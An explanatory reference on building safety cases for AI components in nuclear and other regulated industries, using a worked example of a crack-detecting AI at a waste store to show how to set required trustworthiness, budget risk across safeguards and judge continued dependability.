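# Assessing required, initial and continued trustworthiness in safety cases for AI systems

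## What a safety case is, and three claims about trust

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. In Britain the operators of nuclear plants, offshore platforms and railways must produce one. A case that shows a delivery robot is safe in a fenced warehouse does not show that it is safe on a pavement. If the system contains AI, the case must cover a component whose behaviour nobody wrote out line by line. It must establish how much the use depends on that component, whether the component is trustworthy enough for that reliance when it enters service, and whether it will remain so.

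The practice has its roots in the nuclear industry of the 1950s, according to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*. In 1957 a reactor that made plutonium burned for several hours at Windscale. The fire led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, as Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* recounts. The offshore industry adopted safety cases after a worse accident, the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988, which destroyed a North Sea oil platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted by Thompson and Taylor (2018) in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, was that regulation should oblige the operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. Regulations followed in 1992. They required the operator to show that it had adequate systems for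 managing safety and had cut the risk from major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable, according to *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), a review by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. After 30 November 1995 nobody could lawfully run an installation without an accepted case.

Safety cases have spread widely, but it is hard to establish whether they make systems safer. HSE reported evidence of a substantial fall in offshore risk. But of the 21 companies in its management survey, nine said that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other twelve mainly credited the Cullen report. This makes it difficult to separate the effect of writing the case from the effect of the disaster. Habli and colleagues call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor,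 but add that few safety activities of any kind have been properly evaluated, because their effects are so hard to measure.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that could turn out to be false. Evidence is anything people have observed, measured or calculated that bears on a claim. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. The whole case exists to support the top-level claim, which specifies the system's use, its setting and the tolerable risk.

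An invented example will help. A nuclear site photographs its waste containers before they go into a store, and an AI looks for cracks in the images. It handles 5,000 containers a year, of which about 10 are cracked, and a second check stands behind it. The Claims-Arguments-Evidence form (CAE), which the British safety consultancy Adelard developed in the 1990s, would set out part of the site's case like this:

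- Claim: at this site, the AI passes as sound no more than 1 in 10 cracked containers.
- Argument: its record on cracked containers from other sites is a good guide, because the container type, the camera and the lighting are the same.
- Evidence: in a trial on 200 cracked containers from other sites, the AI missed 9.

Authors in a hurry leave out the middle line, but the argument here depends mostly on it. Nine misses in 200 is a reassuring result if the other sites resemble this one, but nearly worthless otherwise.

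CAE also provides standard moves for turning a broad claim into claims that evidence can support directly. *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) lists five, which earlier researchers had drawn from a study of real cases. Concretion makes a vague claim exact, as when "the AI is dependable" becomes "the AI misses no more than 1 in 10". Decomposition splits a claim into parts. Substitution replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object, which is how the trial at other sites can support a claim about this one. Calculation or proof derives a value, and evidence incorporation attaches a result directly to the claim it supports. Each move needs a side claim to justify it. For the substitution in the container case, the side claim is that the sites are alike, and the site's engineers should be ready to defend it.

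Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the same decade, covers similar ground in a diagram. Rectangles hold goals (GSN's word for claims), parallelograms hold the strategies for breaking a goal down, and circles hold the solutions, meaning the evidence. One level up from the CAE example, a GSN diagram might contain:

- Goal: cracked containers enter the store no more often than the site can tolerate.
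- Strategy: argue over the two checks in turn, first the AI and then the check behind it.
- Solution: the trial results for each check.

A full diagram would put a separate goal for each check between the strategy and the solution. It would also add symbols for assumptions and for context, such as the type of container. The choice between the two notations matters much less than what people write in the boxes.

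Charles Haddon-Cave, the judge who investigated the loss of an RAF aircraft that had a completed safety case, has criticised GSN. In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), he warned that a diagram whose top goal is that the system is safe encourages its authors to reason towards that answer. He had also seen GSN drawings that were yards long, and thought people took false comfort from their complexity. Eight years later, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) still listed confirmation bias among the main weaknesses of current practice, along with assurance done after the fact and safety cases treated as a paperwork exercise. Hawkins thinks a better process for building the case will do more to fix these weaknesses than better notations and tools.

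### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the reliance that people place on a system, and trustworthiness is the degree to which the system merits that reliance for a stated task. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*, treat trust as a response that depends on a person's history, culture and alternatives as well as on the technology. People may use a service they do not fully trust because they see no other option. Drawing on earlier organisational research, they add that "A trusts B" is too crude and needs a task and a condition, as in "A trusts B to do X when Z pertains". It helps to specify trustworthiness in the same way, because an AI that deserves reliance for finding cracks in painted steel may deserve none for finding cracks in concrete.

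People can trust an AI more or less than its performance warrants, and both can happen at the container site. Suppose that in a typical year the AI flags 9 of the 10 cracked containers, along with 2% of the sound ones, which is about 100. The second check is an inspector who looks at every image. After months of agreeing with the AI, the inspector may start to over-rely on it and only glance at the containers it passes, so the cracked one it missed goes into the store. A different inspector may under-rely on the AI, noticing that only 9 of the 109 or so flags in a year are real, about 1 in 12, and beginning to dismiss them. Some of those 9 cracked containers then go into the store. The AI performs identically in both cases, so testing it alone would not distinguish them.

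*Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) is a plan for research and regulation that the consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). It lists "overreliance and second guessing" among the factors that can raise the risk of a deployment. It also says, in a point that fits the second inspector, that an AI with no safety role of its own can still add risk if it fails often or raises many false alarms, because this strains operators and other plant systems.

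A safety case has to argue mainly about trustworthiness, because people's confidence in a system is not evidence that the system deserves it. But how much people rely on the AI affects what the rest of the system can do when the AI is wrong. The case therefore also has to address reliance wherever a person acts as a safeguard, meaning something outside the AI that limits the harm from its failure.

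### Three claims in place of one

This reference divides the question of whether to rely on an AI component into three claims. Required trustworthiness is how dependable the component must be, given what depends on it and what else guards against its failure. Initial trustworthiness is whether the component meets that requirement when it enters service. Continued trustworthiness is whether it still meets the requirement as the system, its users and its surroundings change. These are working terms rather than an established standard, though the ideas behind them have clear precedent.

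The closest precedent is TIGARS, a British and Japanese project on self-driving vehicles in which Adelard was a partner. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) hold in the project's collected technical notes, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, that to assure a system one must identify how much trust in it is needed, whether it is trustworthy enough initially, and whether it will remain so. They apply the same pattern to the components inside the vehicle, where the claims are that a component's required behaviour is defined and valid, that the component meets its requirements when deployed, and that it will continue to do so for a future time frame.

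The first claim, about required trustworthiness, differs between the whole vehicle and a component such as the camera software. For the vehicle, it concerns how much trustworthiness is needed. For the component, it concerns whether engineers have asked for the right behaviour. A good statement of required trustworthiness covers both what the component must do and how dependably it must do it. "Find cracks" leaves out how dependably, and "be right 99% of the time" leaves out the task. The container AI could meet the 99% requirement without finding any cracks. Only 10 containers in 5,000 are cracked, so an AI that passed every container would be right 99.8% of the time.

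Neither part can be settled until someone states how the system will be used. Bloomfield and colleagues (2019) describe how vehicle developers tend to start with a platform for trying out technology and turn it into a product in stages. They argue that without a stated vision of how the technology will be used, nobody can assess how trustworthy it must be. A vehicle that becomes a key part of a city's transport system will face more onerous requirements than a prototype on a test track, and its developers may discover those requirements only after they have fixed a design that cannot meet them.

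The TIGARS notes also divide the claim of continued trustworthiness into three parts. Bloomfield and colleagues ask for confidence that the organisation will detect when a change is needed, that the changes it agrees on will be adequate, and that it will carry them out. These claims are more about the organisation than the software, so an engineer who treats continued trustworthiness as a property of the model alone will leave most of the claim without a supporting argument.

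The 2026 route map brings the first of the three terms, "required trustworthiness", into nuclear regulation. Adelard uses it in passing to mean the trustworthiness a deployment needs, given the consequences of the AI failing and how hard that failure is to detect. Adelard offers no matching terms for the other two claims.

Toreini and colleagues use "initial trust" for people's first impression of a system and "continuous trust" for how later events, such as a data breach, alter that impression. The terms sound like two of the claims above, but they describe people's attitudes, not the system itself. Users can lose trust in a system that has not changed, or keep trusting one that no longer deserves it.

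Aviation has long made a similar distinction between initial and continuing airworthiness. For initial airworthiness, the regulator certifies a design, called the type, once the manufacturer has shown that it meets the certification requirements, and then certifies each new aircraft that conforms to it. Continuing airworthiness covers everything afterwards, including scheduled maintenance, defect reports, and orders from the regulator to inspect or repair a whole fleet. The requirement comes before both. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must be so rare that none is expected in the whole operational life of all aircraft of the type, which works out at about one in a billion flight hours.

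The comparison with airworthiness is helpful up to a point. Metal fatigues and seals perish, so continuing airworthiness largely means restoring the aircraft to its approved condition. A trained model does not wear out if its developers leave it alone, but the camera, the lighting, the containers and the inspector's habits all change around it. An engineer could confirm every year that the software matches the approved version bit for bit without learning whether it still finds cracks. Retraining raises the opposite difficulty because it changes the model itself, which makes it more like a new design than a repair.

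### Three errors that a single claim hides

A safety case that puts all its evidence under one claim, "the AI is trustworthy", loses the distinction between required, initial and continued trustworthiness. Three short examples show how.

In the first, the container site requires its AI to find cracks at least 1 mm wide on the container wall. The AI finds every one of them, in trials and in service, but the requirement is wrong. The leaks come from much finer cracks around the lid weld, which it left out. Further testing will not expose the error, because the testers judge the results against the same requirement. To find it, someone has to re-examine how the containers leak.

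The second case is real and involves no AI. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in flight over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched an exposed hot pipe. All 14 people aboard died. The requirement to keep fuel away from pipes at 400 degrees was correct and uncontroversial, but the aircraft did not meet it. According to Haddon-Cave, it had failed to do so for decades because of poor design and modifications from the 1960s onwards. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the aircraft's safety case to the original manufacturers, who produced extensive paperwork concluding that it was safe. Yet 40% of the risks in the case were still open or poorly mitigated, including the one that caused the deaths, and the case did not address the lack of fire suppression in the bay where the fire began. The engineers and crews at the aircraft's home base had no part in writing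 the case, and very few knew it existed.

In the third case, the container site has a sound requirement, and the AI meets it on the day it enters service. Two years later the site changes its supplier, and the new containers have a matt coating on which cracks show up faintly. The AI now misses 4 cracked containers in 10, up from fewer than 1 in 10. Nobody has changed the software and the trial report is still accurate, but it describes containers that the site no longer buys. With only about 10 cracked containers a year, the misses could go on for a long time before anyone saw a pattern. Older systems have the same problem. Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases for ageing military aircraft because they were based on the aircraft "as designed" and ignored its deterioration since. The Nimrod, one such aircraft, was used more heavily from the late 1990s, and its retirement date kept moving back.

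A good trial result answers only one of the three questions, whether the component met its stated requirement under the conditions of the trial. Under the single claim, however, it looks like support in all three cases. The cases also need different remedies, often from different people. In the first, the site must rewrite the requirement; in the second, the Nimrod's fault had to be mended or its flights stopped; and in the third, the site must monitor the AI in use. An author who keeps the claims separate must at least notice when one of them has no evidence.

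### What machine learning changes

Conventional safety engineering has a well-tried way of arguing that a system meets its requirements. As Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, engineers identify the hazards, derive requirements that control them, specify the system's behaviour, and then build to the specifications. Validation means showing that the requirements would keep the system safe in its environment. Engineers' assumptions about that environment are often the hardest part to get right. Verification means showing three things: the specification captures the requirements (intent), the finished system matches the specification (correctness), and anything in the system that does not derive from the requirements does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). The method depends on near-complete understanding of how the critical parts work, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for AI and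 machine learning.

One reason is that the system's behaviour comes from data. In training, an algorithm adjusts the numerical weights of a network, often millions or billions of them, until the outputs on a set of examples are good enough. The developers then hope, as Bloomfield and Rushby put it, that a system which works on the training examples will work on all similar ones. But it can be hard to judge which inputs are similar enough. Any inspector would have thought the matt containers were similar to the old ones. So part of the argument that used to be about the design is now about the training examples, and it weakens as the inputs in service differ more from those examples.

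Specifications are incomplete because developers use machine learning mainly for tasks that nobody knows how to write down. No engineer can define what a crack looks like in terms of pixel values, for example. Adelard notes that when a model learns from data, there may be only high-level requirements, which the model implements directly, and that failure then becomes harder to define. Without a full specification, there is little to check the system against except more labelled examples.

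Researchers have tried to fill the gap with exactly defined properties, such as pointwise robustness. A classifier f is robust at an input x if f(y) = f(x) for every input y in some small region η around x. For the container AI, this would mean that slightly brightening a few pixels never changes the verdict on a given image. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that this helps much, because there is no principled way to choose η or to list in advance all the images x that the system will meet. One could add that an AI that calls a cracked container sound, and keeps doing so however the pixels vary within η, is also robust at that point. In the TIGARS notes, Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that pointwise robustness is not evidence that the system as a whole is robust.

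The internals of a neural network are also opaque. In conventional code, an engineer can find the lines that implement a requirement and ask what the remaining lines are for. A network's weights do not divide this way, which particularly undermines the innocuity argument because nobody can identify the parts that the requirements did not call for. Opacity also makes some failures hard to spot from outside. Adelard describes plausible but wrong outputs that may go unnoticed until they begin to harm other parts of the plant. An assessor also cannot easily estimate how often inputs unlike the training data will cause failures, and further training can change that rate.

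The older methods are still of some use because a model runs inside a lot of ordinary software. When Bloomfield and colleagues ran conventional code analysis on YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program, they found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero, and unchecked operations that could load incorrect but plausible weights into the network. Loading the wrong weights could spoil a well-trained model without causing a visible crash.

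Bloomfield and Rushby see two broad responses for the model itself, with a spectrum between them. One is to build up direct evidence about the learned component and claim credit for it in the safety case. The other is to design the system so that its safety depends on the component as little as possible, with simpler and better-understood parts acting as guards. They lean towards the second, but concede that it has a limit. A guard on a self-driving car needs data on where the other vehicles are, which is difficult to provide without using machine learning again.

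## Working out how much trust the system must bear

Engineers need to know how good a model has to be, whether they gather evidence about the model itself or build guards around it. This requirement depends mostly on the use, so a site can work out much of it before choosing an AI. Mistakes also tend to happen in setting the requirement. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that accidents in modern aircraft have come from safety requirements that did not cover the hazards, and none from builders failing to meet the requirements. Its example is the fatal crashes of Boeing 737s with MCAS, an automatic control system whose developers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

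For an AI component, the work comes down to six steps:

1. Define the use and the operating conditions, meaning the inputs, environment, users and tasks for which the safety case claims to hold.
2. Find the hazards.
3. Trace how a failure of the AI could contribute to each one.
4. Set a tolerable risk.
5. Allocate a share of that risk to the AI.
6. Write the result as a requirement that someone can test.

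Engineers usually have to repeat the hazard analysis, because a measure against one hazard can create another. For instance, if they install a fire suppression system, they must then consider what happens when it fails.

### Defining the use and finding the hazards

The container site could describe its use of the AI as follows. Each year 5,000 painted steel containers of a single type arrive, and any cracks are in the wall or around the lid weld. A fixed camera photographs each container under fixed lamps, and the AI classifies it as sound or cracked. A worker examines the flagged containers by hand. The containers the AI passes go through an independent second check and then into the store, where a cracked one may leak.

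Bloomfield and Rushby warn against defining the system too narrowly, as only the equipment or the algorithm. At this site, the system includes the camera, the lamps, the worker, the second check and the records that match each image to a container. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a companion to the route map, recommends modelling such a system from several viewpoints, including its architecture, the tasks people do and the supply chain. Analysts then go through each model with guidewords, short prompts such as "more", "less" and "other" that engineers use in hazard studies of chemical plants. For example, "less" could suggest that an image is too dark, and "other" that it shows the wrong container. Adelard also proposes prompts about misplaced trust for analysing the people involved.

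Part of the result for the container site might look like this:

| What goes wrong | What follows | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| The AI passes a cracked container | A possible leak in the store, unless the second check finds the crack | Nobody, from the verdict alone |
| The AI flags a sound container | A needless examination by hand | The worker who examines it |
| The AI gives no verdict | The line stops | Everyone, at once |
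| Dirt builds up on the lens | Faint cracks vanish from the images | Perhaps nobody for months |
| An image goes under the wrong container number | A cracked container gets a sound one's verdict | The second check, if it works from the container itself |

Adelard uses medical terms to trace how an AI failure happens. A pathology is an unwanted behaviour of the AI, such as a bias towards one answer. Its causes lie in the data, the algorithm or the software, and it may or may not have symptoms that an operator can see. Different kinds of AI have different pathologies. A classifier such as the container AI may rely on the wrong features of an image, but it does not invent facts as a chatbot can.

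Adelard warns that the opacity of an AI component weakens any claim to have found all the hazards. Hazards are much easier to identify when the AI's output is narrow. The container AI can only output "sound" or "cracked", so it can be wrong in only two ways, even if nobody can predict which images will cause the errors. An AI that summarises plant data for operators can fail in many more ways, because it can also leave out a critical fact or slant the whole picture. Adelard considers it unlikely that anyone could list every sequence of actions a fully autonomous AI might take.

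### Deciding what is safe enough

British safety law mostly requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A risk is ALARP when reducing it further would take far more money, time or trouble than the added safety justifies. This test compares options, so a site must show that its AI is a better choice than the conventional alternatives, not just that it does no harm. Adelard points out that if engineers limit an AI's outputs to a range that is always safe, replacing the AI with a random number generator would be just as safe. Adelard doubts that an AI could pass the test if it brought only marginal benefits on some inputs and added significant new ways to fail.

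A second approach is to require that the AI be no worse than the person or system it replaces. This is appealing because we don't expect human inspectors to be perfect. It also lets the site count the harm that the AI prevents. The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators' joint paper *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) gives the example of an AI that takes over hazardous work in a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling dangerous material. The risk that the AI damages the cabinet may be negligible compared with the radiation dose that operators no longer receive.

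But the public may expect more than equal performance. Bloomfield and Rushby report a judgement that deaths caused by autonomous vehicles are 100 times less tolerable than deaths in accidents caused by human drivers. They regard setting a tolerable level of risk as a social and political matter that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety led HSE to publish its reasoning in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. Average performance also hides the fact that copies of a model share the same blind spots, while different inspectors have different ones.

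Bloomfield and Rushby note that minor risks can become intolerable when many people face them. If 50 sites install the same AI and each accepts one missed crack in 10,000 years, the expected rate across all the sites is about one every 200 years. A fault common to all the copies could also cause several missed cracks at once.

### Dividing the risk budget

Suppose the container site decides that at most 0.0001 cracked containers a year, or one every 10,000 years, may enter the store undetected. This limit is only part of the budget for leaks, because sound containers can also corrode or be damaged in the store. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar point about AI services, where mundane failures such as a faulty update use up part of the risk budget.

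A cracked container reaches the store only if the AI passes it and the second check then misses it. The expected number per year is therefore:

cracked containers arriving × AI miss rate × second check's miss rate

The miss rate of the AI is the share of cracked containers that it passes as sound. About 10 cracked containers arrive each year, and the second check misses 1 in 100 of those that the AI has missed. The site can now solve for the AI's miss rate:

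maximum AI miss rate = 0.0001 ÷ (10 × 0.01) = 0.001

So the AI may miss at most 1 cracked container in 1,000. The figure for the second check must be measured on containers the AI missed, since these may be harder than average for any check to catch.

The requirement depends heavily on the rest of the system. Without the second check, the AI could miss at most 1 in 100,000 cracked containers. With a second check that misses 1 in 10, the limit would be 1 in 10,000. If a supplier's quality fell and 50 cracked containers arrived each year, the limit would tighten from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, even if the AI and the second check stayed the same.

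In the earlier trial, the AI missed 9 cracked containers in 200. At that rate, it would miss 45 times as many at this site as the budget allows. The sample claim of 1 in 10 would be 100 times too weak, though neither number looked alarming before the budget was worked out.

An AI can also outperform humans and still exceed the budget. Suppose the previous inspectors missed 1 cracked container in 20. An AI that missed 1 in 100 would miss a fifth as many, but still ten times as many as the budget allows. Its lower miss rate is a reason to prefer it to the inspectors, but does not make the remaining risk tolerable. In this case, the comparison also suggests that the site was already well over its budget with the inspectors.

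### Adding a limit on false alarms

A limit on misses alone is too easy to meet, because an AI that flags every container misses nothing. The site therefore also limits the AI to flagging at most 1% of sound containers. With 4,990 sound containers a year, that allows about 50 needless checks a year.

This limit exists partly because of cost, but false alarms can also make a site less safe, because workers learn to dismiss flags. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the worker would see about 60 flags a year, of which 10 would be real. At 10%, the worker would see about 509, and only 1 in 51 would be real. Each needless check also requires the worker to handle a container of radioactive waste, and they could drop it or be exposed to radiation.

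Unnecessary shutdowns in a power station can have a similar effect. The three regulators describe an AI that has no control over the reactor but analyses a turbine's maintenance data and recommends less maintenance. If that advice leads to more unneeded turbine shutdowns, the reactor also shuts down more often, and its safety systems have to act more often than they should.

### Writing a requirement that someone can test

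Adelard advises against absolute requirements such as "find all cracks", because no AI component answers correctly on every input. A usable requirement specifies the range of inputs and the acceptable level of performance, which may differ with the size of a defect, its location or the type of error. The container site might write:

- On containers of the listed type, photographed by the site's camera under its fixed lamps, the AI shall pass as sound no more than 1 in 1,000 of those with a crack at least 0.1 mm wide in the wall or lid weld.
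- Under the same conditions, it shall flag no more than 1 in 100 of those without such a crack.

The crack width has to come from a study of how the containers leak. The requirement should also state the expected mix of containers and cracks, since a model usually performs best on the kinds of input that were common in its training data.

The site must also decide how sure it wants to be. Bloomfield and Rushby separate how safe a system is from how confident anyone can be in that assessment. A claim of "1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence" leaves a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong about the rate. Demonstrating a rate that low takes far more cracked containers than the site receives in a year.

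The three regulators state that there is currently no method to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. For a task as narrow as the container AI's, a trial can at least estimate the miss rate, provided the cracks in the trial resemble those in service. The regulators' warning applies most strongly to that condition, and to systems whose failures are harder to define. The requirement still needs a number. If the site cannot show that its AI meets 1 in 1,000, it knows that it needs a better second check or a different design.

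### Rating the risk without a number

Many uses do not allow the container site's arithmetic. An operator who wants an AI to suggest control settings for a plant may have no count of the occasions on which a bad suggestion would cause harm. For AI in the control and instrumentation systems of nuclear plants, Adelard offers two qualitative tables in its route map. The first rates the risk of deployment by how much the AI does on its own:

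| Level of autonomy | What the AI does | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | Gives operators information | Low |
| Advisory | Suggests actions, which an operator must accept | Low |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions within set limits, under some oversight | Medium |
| Fully autonomous | Plans and carries out complex actions across several systems, with little oversight | High |

These ratings are relative. Adelard stresses that an absolute rating would need the severity and likelihood of the hazardous events in each application. It recommends that the industry develop its methods on systems with up to limited control before attempting full autonomy.

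The second table rates the severity of a deployment, and with it the required trustworthiness, by what a failure would do and whether anything or anyone would detect it:

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detectable failures** | Low | Low | Medium |
| **Undetectable failures** | Low | Medium | High |

A failure is detectable if ordinary monitors catch it easily or if it is obvious to a person, at the time or soon after. It is undetectable if finding it would take deep human analysis, or if the output is plausible but wrong. Undetectable failures raise the trustworthiness requirement because a safeguard can only act on failures it detects. For example, a simple monitor can reject a temperature reading that jumps to an impossible value and hand over to a backup, but the plant will keep using a reading that is wrong by a believable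 amount until other systems are affected. The AI itself therefore has to prevent failures of the second kind.

A single component can belong in both rows of the table. If the container AI gives no verdict, the failure is detectable, but if it passes a cracked container, its verdict looks the same as a correct one. The second check will catch 99 in 100 of these errors, though the table can't represent a failure that is 99% detectable. A site that can quantify how well its safeguards work will get a more precise requirement from the arithmetic than from the table.

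Adelard leaves the frequency of failure out of the second table because it is hard to estimate for an AI. Leaving it out also makes sense logically, because the table is meant to help a site decide how dependable the AI must be. If the site could enter a low expected failure rate, it could lower the standard by relying on a claim it has yet to prove. But the omission also removes a frequency that the site often knows, which is how often it depends on the AI. A site with 10 cracked containers a year would get the same rating as a site with 1,000, although the second needs an AI that is 100 times as reliable.

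According to Adelard, a developer who places an AI in the left-hand column, claiming that it has no impact on safety functions, must give a tangible argument that it cannot interfere with them. It may be impossible to determine which column applies before a full hazard analysis.

### The three regulators' matrix

The 2024 paper by the Canadian, British and American regulators combines autonomy and consequence in one diagram with four regions. AI failure would have little or no impact on safety or security in regions one and two, but could have a significant impact in regions three and four. Autonomy is low in regions one and three and high in regions two and four. The regulators do not claim that the diagram can quantify risk, and they do not present it as official guidance.

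Regions three and four differ in the time available for verification. In region three, people can verify an output before anyone acts on it, as when an AI helps to design a safety system. In region four, verification may be technically possible but too slow, as when an AI optimises a plant's protection algorithms, so either the AI must work properly or sturdier parts of the system must limit the damage. The container AI would be in region three as long as the second check happens before a container enters the store. If the AI's verdict opened the store's gate directly, the AI would move to region four.

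Adelard designed its ratings so that users could map a system onto these regions. Its main addition is detectability, which is different from having time to check. An engineer might have a week to review an AI's design for a cooling system and still approve it because its flaw looks plausible. The regulators recognise this danger and ask for robust verification in region three, because an unrevealed error could significantly affect safety. But their diagram would put that design in the same region as one with an obvious flaw, while Adelard's second table rates the two differently.

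### The argument over fixed levels

Many industries already grade requirements using a system based on IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety. Egawa and Mariani's *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (2022) describes functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on safety systems and other risk reduction measures working correctly. A safety function, such as an emergency stop, brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there when a specific hazardous event threatens. IEC 61508 treats failure probabilistically and assigns each safety function a safety integrity level, which corresponds to a band of tolerable failure rates.

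When levels are fixed, a buyer can order equipment to one, a supplier can build to it, and an assessor knows roughly what evidence to expect. The boundaries between levels also mark where development methods have to change, which discourages developers from treating a critical system as an everyday one with more testing. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that they need different development methods, not just more effort.

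The international standards bodies have so far been more cautious about AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report classifies AI technology by how far existing functional safety standards could apply to it, and classifies uses by their final impact on the system. It then rates the relative risk of each combination qualitatively. The certification firm Nemko lists the lack of specific integrity levels for AI among the report's limitations. ISO/IEC is also preparing a more formal specification. The comment period for the draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which covers examples of application, closed in April 2026.

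Adelard opposes discrete levels for the "assurance challenge", its term for the difficulty of justifying a particular AI. That difficulty depends on how well people can understand the model, explain its behaviour and test it. It also changes as research progresses, so a severe challenge today may be less severe in a few years. The low, medium and high ratings in Adelard's own tables describe the risk of a use, not the difficulty of justifying a model.

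That distinction settles much of the argument. Suppose the container site has two candidate AIs, a small decision tree whose rules an engineer can read and a deep neural network. Both must miss no more than 1 cracked container in 1,000, because the containers and the second check are the same. A fixed level could express that shared requirement well enough. But the work needed to show that each AI meets it could differ enormously, and a level based on the use would conceal that difference. It is still disputed whether following the methods prescribed for an integrity level shows much about a neural network. The introduction to TR 5469 says that machine learning's performance is difficult to guarantee, which gives little support for awarding an AI an integrity level simply because its developers followed a list of methods.

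### How requirements go wrong

A common mistake is to set a target for average accuracy, which counts every error equally. For example, suppose two AIs are available for the container site. AI A misses 1 cracked container in 10 and flags 0.1% of the sound ones, so it makes about 6 errors a year and is 99.9% accurate. AI B misses 1 in 1,000 but flags 1% of the sound ones, so it makes about 50 errors a year and is 99.0% accurate. A buyer who chose by accuracy would pick AI A, even though it lets through 100 times as many cracked containers.

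Weighting errors by their harm corrects this. If the site judges one miss to be as bad as 10,000 needless checks, AI A's yearly total is 1 × 10,000 + 5, or about 10,000. AI B's is 0.01 × 10,000 + 50, or about 150. The weight is open to argument, but AI B has the lower total as long as a miss is worth more than about 45 needless checks. Because the two kinds of error differ in harm, a site should ask a supplier for the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

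An overall miss rate can meet the limit even when the AI performs poorly on one kind of crack. Suppose 1 in 10 of the cracked containers has its crack at the lid weld and the rest have theirs in the wall. An AI that misses 1 in 10,000 wall cracks and 9 in 1,000 lid-weld cracks has an overall miss rate of 0.00099, just inside the limit, although it misses lid-weld cracks 90 times as often as wall cracks. If half the cracks in a new batch are at the lid weld, the overall rate rises to about 0.0046, more than four times the limit. The site can avoid this by setting a separate limit for each kind of crack that differs in how hard it is to see or how badly it leaks. The hazard analysis should identify these kinds of crack.

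The last mistake is to assume that an AI that only gives advice is harmless. Adelard rates informative and advisory systems as low risk in its first table, but adds that such a system could pose a high risk if it could mislead operators about critical decisions. The low rating depends on operators being able to tell good advice from bad. They need time, experience and knowledge to do this, but Adelard observes that sites may adopt AI to speed up work or to employ less skilled operators. People may also trust advice on hard cases because it was right on easy ones, or assume that the AI considered everything they can see.

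At the container site, this mistake would affect the figure for the second check. Suppose the person doing that check sees the AI's verdict first and, reassured by it, misses 1 in 5 of the cracked containers that the AI passed, instead of the assumed 1 in 100. Even if the AI meets its own requirement exactly, the site will then let through 20 times as many cracked containers as its budget allows.

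## Reducing the trust placed in the AI through other safeguards

The container AI is allowed to miss up to 1 cracked container in 1,000 only because a second check backs it up. Such safeguards move part of the burden of proof from a network that nobody fully understands to parts that engineers can check more thoroughly through inspection, calculation or testing. But each safeguard adds its own claims to the safety case, and these need evidence too.

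Adelard describes three ways to justify an AI that will sometimes fail. A site can argue that the failure is tolerable because nothing that uses the AI's output will turn the failure into a hazard, that other parts of the system will stop the failure from causing harm, or that the AI prevents worse risks than it introduces. Separation and fixed limits support the first argument, while monitors, vetoes and human review support the second.

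### Separation and fixed limits

If an AI's failure cannot affect a safety function, the site's operator needs to prove very little about the AI. An AI that searches a plant's logs for trends, on a computer with no link to the shutdown system, might qualify. The operator claims non-interference, meaning that nothing the AI does, including failing, can stop the safety function from working. To support this claim, engineers list every route from the AI to the function, such as shared processors, networks, power supplies and data, and show that each one is blocked. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the mechanisms that enforce such boundaries among the hardest engineering problems in computer science, and advise using only well-proven ones.

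The easiest kind of interference to overlook happens through people, without any signal passing from the AI to the equipment. If the log AI wrongly reports that a cooling pump is healthy, an engineer may postpone maintenance, and the pump may then fail when the plant needs it. Adelard therefore wants operators to know which information came from an AI and how to interpret it. Adelard also thinks a non-interference claim is unlikely to succeed for an AI with much autonomy, because engineers would have to identify everything the AI might do.

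The container site could wire its store's gate so that only the second check can open it. A software crash or a corrupted message from the AI could then never release a container, but a wrong verdict of "sound" could still influence the inspector who does the second check.

A fixed limit lets the AI affect the plant, but only within a safe range. For example, an AI might adjust a coolant flow between 40 and 60 litres a minute, with a mechanical stop that keeps the valve within that range. The site must then claim that the stop holds and that every flow in the range is safe in every plant state the case covers. Ordinary engineering tests can support the claim about the stop, but the claim about the range needs calculations of how the plant behaves. If the AI sets several controls, the calculations must cover combinations of their settings. Adelard warns that an AI can be so sensitive to noise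 that its output oscillates. The site would have to show that rapid swings between safe flows are also safe, or limit how fast the valve can move.

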